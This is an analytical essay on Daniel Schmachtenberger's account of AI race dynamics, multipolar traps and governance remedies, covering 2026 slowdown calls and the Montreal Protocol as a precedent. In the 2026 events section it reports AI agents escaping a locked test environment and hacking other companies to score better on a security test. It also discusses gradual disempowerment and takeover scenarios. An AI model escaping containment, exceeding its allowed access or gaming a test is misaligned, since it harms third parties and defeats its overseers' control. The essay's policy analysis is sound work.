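Schmachtenberger says that if a group builds increasingly general AI to serve a goal narrower than "the thriving of all life in perpetuity", the AI will destroy that thriving. Because companies and rival states all have narrower goals, he concludes that "you cannot safely build increasingly general intelligences" inside capitalism and among competing nations.

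This assumes that the builder's goal becomes the system's goal, which often doesn't happen. A company sells insulin for profit, but the insulin only lowers blood sugar. Hagens made the same distinction, suggesting that profit is the goal of the people who control the AI, not of the AI. Schmachtenberger answered that an AI has whatever goal people code into it, but that they develop it to serve their organization. Both points can be true. A company that cares only about profit might still build an AI that refuses to help poison a river, because customers, insurers or a court would punish the company for building one that helped.

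Sometimes, though, the builder's goal carries over to the software almost unchanged. Websites, for example, rank posts by clicks and watch time because these bring in advertising money. The goal seems most likely to carry over this way when software can measure something that closely tracks the builder's earnings, and when the people harmed are not the paying customers.

If every list of measures is incomplete, any written target for the thriving of all life would be incomplete too, with the same dangers. If safety required a complete goal, even a wise civilization couldn't build safe AI, and Schmachtenberger says only that a wise group "could possibly, possibly" do it. If safety requires only that people notice damage and correct the system in time, companies and states might manage it too, though they would often have reasons not to. His argument supports the view that present institutions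 make safe general AI harder to build, but not that they make it impossible.

### Work between the two views

Some researchers have described how AI could ruin the world even if no system rebels and no builder intends much harm. Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher at Berkeley, gave an example in his 2021 essay *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like*. Companies hand more and more of their management to AI, because those that do so grow faster. Automated companies begin to trade mainly with one another, and no board can slow its own company without losing to a competitor. Eventually the companies use up resources people need to live, such as farmland and drinking water.

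Critch calls this a robust agent-agnostic process because it leads to the same outcome whoever plays each part. If someone refuses, someone else steps in. This idea strengthens the civilization analogy where it is weakest, because a process can be very hard to stop without having one goal or one mind. Alexander had imagined something similar in *Ascended Economy?* (2016). He compared an automated economy to strategy games in which players mine resources to build weapons, then use the weapons to conquer more land to mine. He conceded that he "probably went too far".

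*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that economies and states serve people partly because they depend on them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. As AI takes over these roles, employers and governments have less reason to care what people want, and people have less power to make them care. According to the paper, this could end in an existential catastrophe even without a sudden leap in AI's abilities or an openly hostile AI system.

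Their argument changes what Yudkowsky's objection implies. He points out that tobacco companies consist entirely of humans, who might balk at being turned into paperclips. That is a good reason to fear today's corporations less than a superintelligence, but automation would remove this safeguard and make the civilizational superintelligence Schmachtenberger describes more dangerous.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such gradual scenarios for their shared assumption that AI keeps advancing without interruption while people lose power. That assumption is open to doubt, because people who are losing their incomes can vote, strike or riot while they still have some influence, and data centres need a fairly orderly society. Unrest might therefore halt the process early, but it could also persuade governments to automate their police.

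Joe Edelman and colleagues come closest to Schmachtenberger's remedy in *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025). They argue that an AI that does exactly what its organization wants can still cause harm if the organization's goals conflict with everyone else's, so researchers should align AI systems and institutions together. They propose "thick models of value", which would describe what people care about in more detail than a list of preferences or a score can. A more detailed description would help, but Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem could still apply if the description were incomplete and fixed, so how easily people could revise it would matter as much as how detailed it was.

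*Metacrisis as a Framework for AI Governance*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposes that AI governance researchers adopt Schmachtenberger's view of civilization. These researchers already worry about competitive races and about one catastrophe making another more likely. The essay recommends more research on how AI and other risks amplify each other, and would treat aligning economic and political institutions as part of AI alignment. It argues that civilization has long been misaligned, citing Easter Island, the Maya and Mesopotamia, where overfarming and deforestation contributed to collapse. These examples are weak evidence about civilization in general because they leave out the societies that lasted.

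The essay's practical suggestions don't depend on those cases. They include AI advisers for governments, AI that helps people cooperate, and research on how a small group could use AI to seize power. Researchers were already working on all of these, so adopting the framework would mostly change how much effort each one gets.

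## Why AI developers race, and what he proposes instead

Several people building the most powerful AI systems have said that such systems could kill everyone. In the 2023 conversation on The Great Simplification, Schmachtenberger explained why they build them anyway.

Schmachtenberger starts with differences in temperament. People excited by a new technology go straight to market, while people worried about it spend months and money on safety analysis. If the worried people conclude that nobody should build the product, they earn nothing and have no power to stop anyone else. If they find a safe way to build it, they have spent money on safety that a rival spent on performance. The first company to market gets users, then revenue, then lobbyists who help write the rules, while those who did the analysis "run tiny nonprofits that nobody listens to".

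Limited liability makes this worse. He says that when a product does great damage, the company pays a fine and the people who made the decision keep their gains. That is a little too strong, since courts can hold executives responsible for their own crimes. But even perfect courts can't take more from a company than it has. Suppose a company worth $10 billion releases a product with a 1% chance of doing $5 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $50 billion, but the owners' expected loss is only $100 million (1% of $10 billion), a five-hundredth as much.

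Governments could regulate AI developers, but they want the economic growth that pays for armies and alliances, and they fear that a rival such as China won't do the same. This is a multipolar trap between states on top of the one between companies.

Hagens asked why a company would build something that might kill its own customers. Schmachtenberger compared such companies to countries that acquire nuclear weapons, and added that the people who try to build general AI are the ones who don't expect it to kill everyone. This selection effect is probably the most underrated part of his account. Even if experts judged the risk correctly on average, the builders would tend to be those who judged it too low.

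### The argument that nobody can stop

In the 2024 conversation on The Great Simplification, he added a psychological explanation. He said he had never seen so many smart people fall so quickly into motivated reasoning, in which people find arguments for what they already want to do. Founders of AI companies, he said, argue that general AI is coming whatever anyone does. They reason that if nobody can control it, it hardly matters who built it, but if somebody can, whoever gets there first will run everything. They conclude that they should try to be first and needn't feel guilty about a race they couldn't have stopped.

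He finds it suspicious that everyone who argues this way concludes that they are the right person to win, and that nobody offers to help a better-qualified rival. OpenAI did promise something like that in its 2018 charter, which says it will stop competing with and start assisting a safety-conscious project that comes close to general AI first. But the leading companies are still competing.

A convenient argument can still be correct, and under Schmachtenberger's own theory, a developer who abstains alone loses. The argument's weak point is its assumption that joining the race doesn't change the odds of disaster. The table shows one developer's expected payoff, using made-up numbers. Winning is worth 100, finishing together is worth 50 to each developer, and losing is worth 0. If both race, each is equally likely to win. The chance of disaster is 10% if neither races, 20% if one does and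 30% if both do. A disaster replaces these payoffs with a loss of *D* for each developer.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer races** | 80 − 0.2*D* | 35 − 0.3*D* |
| **Developer holds back** | 45 − 0.1*D* | −0.2*D* |

If *D* is 0, racing is better in both columns, and the two developers fall into the usual trap of getting 35 each when they could have had 45. But if *D* is more than 350, holding back is better whatever the rival does. So a founder who thinks a disaster would do far more harm than winning would do good needs another reason to race, such as a belief that losing to this particular rival would itself be a disaster, or that another careful developer makes a disaster less likely.

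### OpenAI and Anthropic

Schmachtenberger's main examples are two companies founded with safety aims. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit, partly out of fear that Google's DeepMind would control general AI alone. Some of its staff left to found Anthropic because they wanted more attention to safety, and Anthropic then took $300 million from Google. In 2024 he repeated a joke from the field that the fastest way to increase AI risk is to start an AI safety organization.

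In 2023 Schmachtenberger wrongly called OpenAI a public corporation and a "wholly-owned subsidiary of Microsoft". Microsoft was its largest investor, but a nonprofit board controlled the company, and its shares did not trade publicly. After a reorganization in October 2025, Microsoft held about 27%. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) lists the company under its current name, OpenAI Group PBC. A PBC, or public benefit corporation, is a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. His broader point still holds, because an investor can have a great deal of influence without owning the company. When the nonprofit board fired Sam Altman, the chief executive, in November 2023, Microsoft offered to hire him and his staff, and he returned as chief executive within days.

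The companies give different reasons for what they do. Thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* quotes OpenAI as saying that the core of its mission includes making sure increasingly powerful AI benefits everyone. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gives a fuller defence in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He argues that many groups can build powerful AI, so the size of the risk depends on how they do it. He says a careful company at the front can publish safety methods for others to copy, and its practices attract staff whom rivals also want. Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic, and says those companies then become more interested in it. He calls this a "Race to the Top".

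If he is right, an extra developer could lower the chance of disaster, and the sums in the table would change. But his evidence is mostly his own experience, and he concedes that being ahead "also accelerates the field". Outsiders can see which safety practices spread between companies, but they can't easily tell how much sooner dangerous systems will arrive because Anthropic exists.

### Agreements and the burden of proof

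Schmachtenberger's first way out of the race is a binding agreement. Since nobody can enforce one between countries, each side has to be able to check that the other isn't cheating. With AI this is only partly possible. Inspectors could find a data centre that draws as much power as a city, but they would have trouble finding a better algorithm or a model running inside a military base.

He insists that a deal is still possible and that the frontrunners should offer it. A country or company with no chance of winning may have to race for its own security, but one that might win can propose limits from a position of strength. He thinks the frontrunners call the race unstoppable because they hope to win it. He adds that the world spends a lot on arms races and almost nothing on learning how to stop them.

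His second proposal is to make developers show that a system is safe before they proceed, when the possible harm is uncertain, catastrophic and irreversible. Regulators acted on leaded petrol only after it had caused harm. He doesn't think people would survive that approach with much more powerful technology.

Drug companies already work under a rule like this, but a drug has a stated use and a trial can end. Schmachtenberger told Hagens that nobody can prove they have anticipated every consequence, though he thinks companies use this as an excuse for not trying. So the standard has to be lower than proof, and somebody has to judge whether a developer has met it. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, doubts that anyone can do this well yet. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), he supports giving governments the power to block models, but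 expects contested judgment calls because the science of risk assessment is immature. He prefers limits on the computing power companies use for AI research, which are probably easier to check.

### A third attractor

Both proposals need an authority that can enforce them, and Schmachtenberger fears such an authority almost as much as the race. He thinks civilization is heading for one of two attractors, the mathematical term for states that a system tends to settle into. In the first, rivals keep competing until one of their technologies causes a catastrophe. In the second, a single power becomes strong enough to prevent every catastrophe, and nothing can restrain it when corrupt people take it over.

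AI makes the second outcome more stable. Earlier despots could collect people's letters but couldn't read them all. Software can, and it can also locate people in a room from the way Wi-Fi signals bounce off them. Schmachtenberger therefore also rejects replacing markets with an AI planner that would charge everyone for the damage they do. The planner might price pollution correctly, but whoever controlled it would control everything else.

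His "third attractor" is a stable state that would have enough global coordination to prevent catastrophes while keeping checks on power. He compares computation to the printing press, which made modern democracy possible. If people designed a democracy today, he says, they would consider digital identity, cryptographic records of where information came from, and AI that combines many people's views. The AI would help people make decisions together, not rule them.

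The choice between catastrophe and tyranny is less stark than he suggests. Countries already accept binding rules on single subjects, such as civil aviation, without creating a world government. A set of narrow treaties might achieve much of what he wants. He would probably reply that there are too many risks to treat one at a time.

*Metacrisis as a Framework for AI Governance* names Taiwan's digital democracy as one of his examples. In 2014 students occupied the legislature to protest against a trade deal with China. At a minister's invitation, volunteer programmers then set up vTaiwan, a process for debating new laws. vTaiwan used software called Polis, in which people post short statements and vote on each other's but can't reply, so they have little to gain from insults. The software groups people who vote alike and highlights statements that all the groups support.

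In 2015 vTaiwan took up the dispute over Uber. People split into camps for and against the company, but both wanted fair rules, with registered and insured cars. The following year, the government drew on these points when it let licensed taxis work through apps. By 2018 vTaiwan had handled 26 issues, and about 80% had led to some government action.

But the government had no duty to follow the results, most topics concerned the digital economy, and the participants were self-selected. In 2024 Taiwan's digital ministry addressed the self-selection by inviting a random sample. About 450 citizens discussed fraudulent online advertisements, many of them deepfakes, and within months the legislature required platforms to verify their advertisers' identities.

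This is evidence that software can help people find agreement they miss in ordinary politics. But Taiwan's government could make Uber obey the result, and no government has that power over everyone in the AI race. Finding hidden agreement also doesn't help much when the rivals already agree in public and keep racing.

### Is this specific enough to act on?

Critics can fairly call the third attractor vague. Schmachtenberger describes what it must achieve, but not which institutions would achieve it or why they would be stable. *Metacrisis as a Framework for AI Governance*, which is sympathetic to him, says that metacrisis theory tends not to explore policy proposals in detail.

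He made his most specific proposals at the end of the 2024 conversation on The Great Simplification. He said voters should press legislators to slow down every conflict that could lead to a world war, before anyone works out the long-term settlement. They should do the same for technologies approaching irreversible harm. He said lobbyists can change sides, journalists can investigate AI companies, and environmental groups can check claims about AI's benefits before repeating them. He also warned that changing a law isn't enough, because the companies that lose money will hire more lobbyists and change it back.

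Except for the burden of proof, these steps are modest, and he admits that nobody has comprehensive suggestions. A legislature could write the burden of proof into law. By December 2026, OpenAI's leaders were themselves saying that labs should prove their safety measures before building smarter systems, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026).

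### The calls to slow down in 2026

Events in 2026 test his account of the race. In July, employees of the leading companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, which now has 1,386 signatures. It says that every company and country is "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the automation of AI research, and that the world lacks the tools to control its pace. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools. They asked for the ability to slow down later, but did not commit anyone to doing so.

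A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a locked test environment and hacked into at least two other companies to score better on a security test. Altman said this forced the company to pause training (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). So an alarming enough accident can lead a company to stop for a while.

*Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development* (Isaac, 2026) reported that Amodei called for a global slowdown in September, and that Altman, Elon Musk and DeepMind's Demis Hassabis agreed. Schmachtenberger had said in 2024 that those leading the race insist most strongly that nobody can stop. He hadn't predicted that these leaders would ask governments to slow them all down. But Amodei still calls a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states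 must not build powerful AI first, which is the argument Schmachtenberger described.

Then, on 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of building its next model, by at least six weeks. The company wanted to improve security and alignment first, and no incident had prompted the decision. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him calling six weeks "very substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

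The six-week delay does very little to slow the race. Lifland estimates that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher. Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime, which offsets about 95% of the delay. His estimate doesn't measure the value of better security, which was the delay's main purpose.

Waiting before using a new model to help build the next one slows AI development more. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait, and Amodei wants a law requiring 60 to 90 days. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by about four months. They used the AI Futures Project's model, so their result does not independently support Lifland's. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small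 would take many years of slowdown, and therefore a deal with China.

All this fits Schmachtenberger's account fairly well, because the step a company took alone required little sacrifice, while the more demanding ones await a law. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, which fits his account less well. One morning's trading is weak evidence, but investors didn't obviously punish restraint.

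David Sacks, a White House adviser, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that companies shape rules to suit themselves. Schmachtenberger also expects early winners to do this, but by playing down the risks. The charge is more plausible for mandatory audits, which cost a small company proportionally more than a large one, than for a waiting period for models with significantly greater capabilities, which mainly restrains whoever is ahead. A rule can also suit the company that asks for it and still be a good rule, as happened with rules to protect the ozone layer.

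### What the Montreal Protocol had

In 1987 governments agreed in Montreal to cut production of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which were used in refrigerators and spray cans and destroy the ozone layer. DuPont, the largest producer, had come to support limits, and it stood to profit from selling substitutes. Every member of the United Nations has since joined the treaty, and countries have phased out about 99% of the chemicals it controls. The negotiators acted before scientists had settled what caused the ozone hole over Antarctica, much as Schmachtenberger's burden of proof would require.

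The treaty had several advantages that AI lacks. American officials estimated that cutting CFCs would prevent so many skin cancers that the benefits would exceed the costs even if the United States acted alone. In the earlier table, *D* was large enough that the biggest player wanted to hold back whatever the others did. Governments don't agree on any comparable estimate for AI. CFCs also had substitutes that kept food cold at a tolerable price, but a slower AI system can't replace a faster one if the goal is to stay ahead of a rival.

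Air samples can also reveal violations of the CFC ban, but not a secret AI training run. In 2018 scientists reported that one of the banned chemicals was declining more slowly than expected. Others traced much of the excess to eastern China, and emissions later fell.

AI has one similar point of control, because very few factories can make the most advanced chips. Governments could restrict the supply to countries that refuse a deal. The Montreal Protocol restricted trade in CFCs with countries outside it, and a country could escape the restriction by joining. Amodei wants the United States to seek China's cooperation on AI safety while "holding the line on export controls", which would mean China couldn't get the chips by joining a deal.
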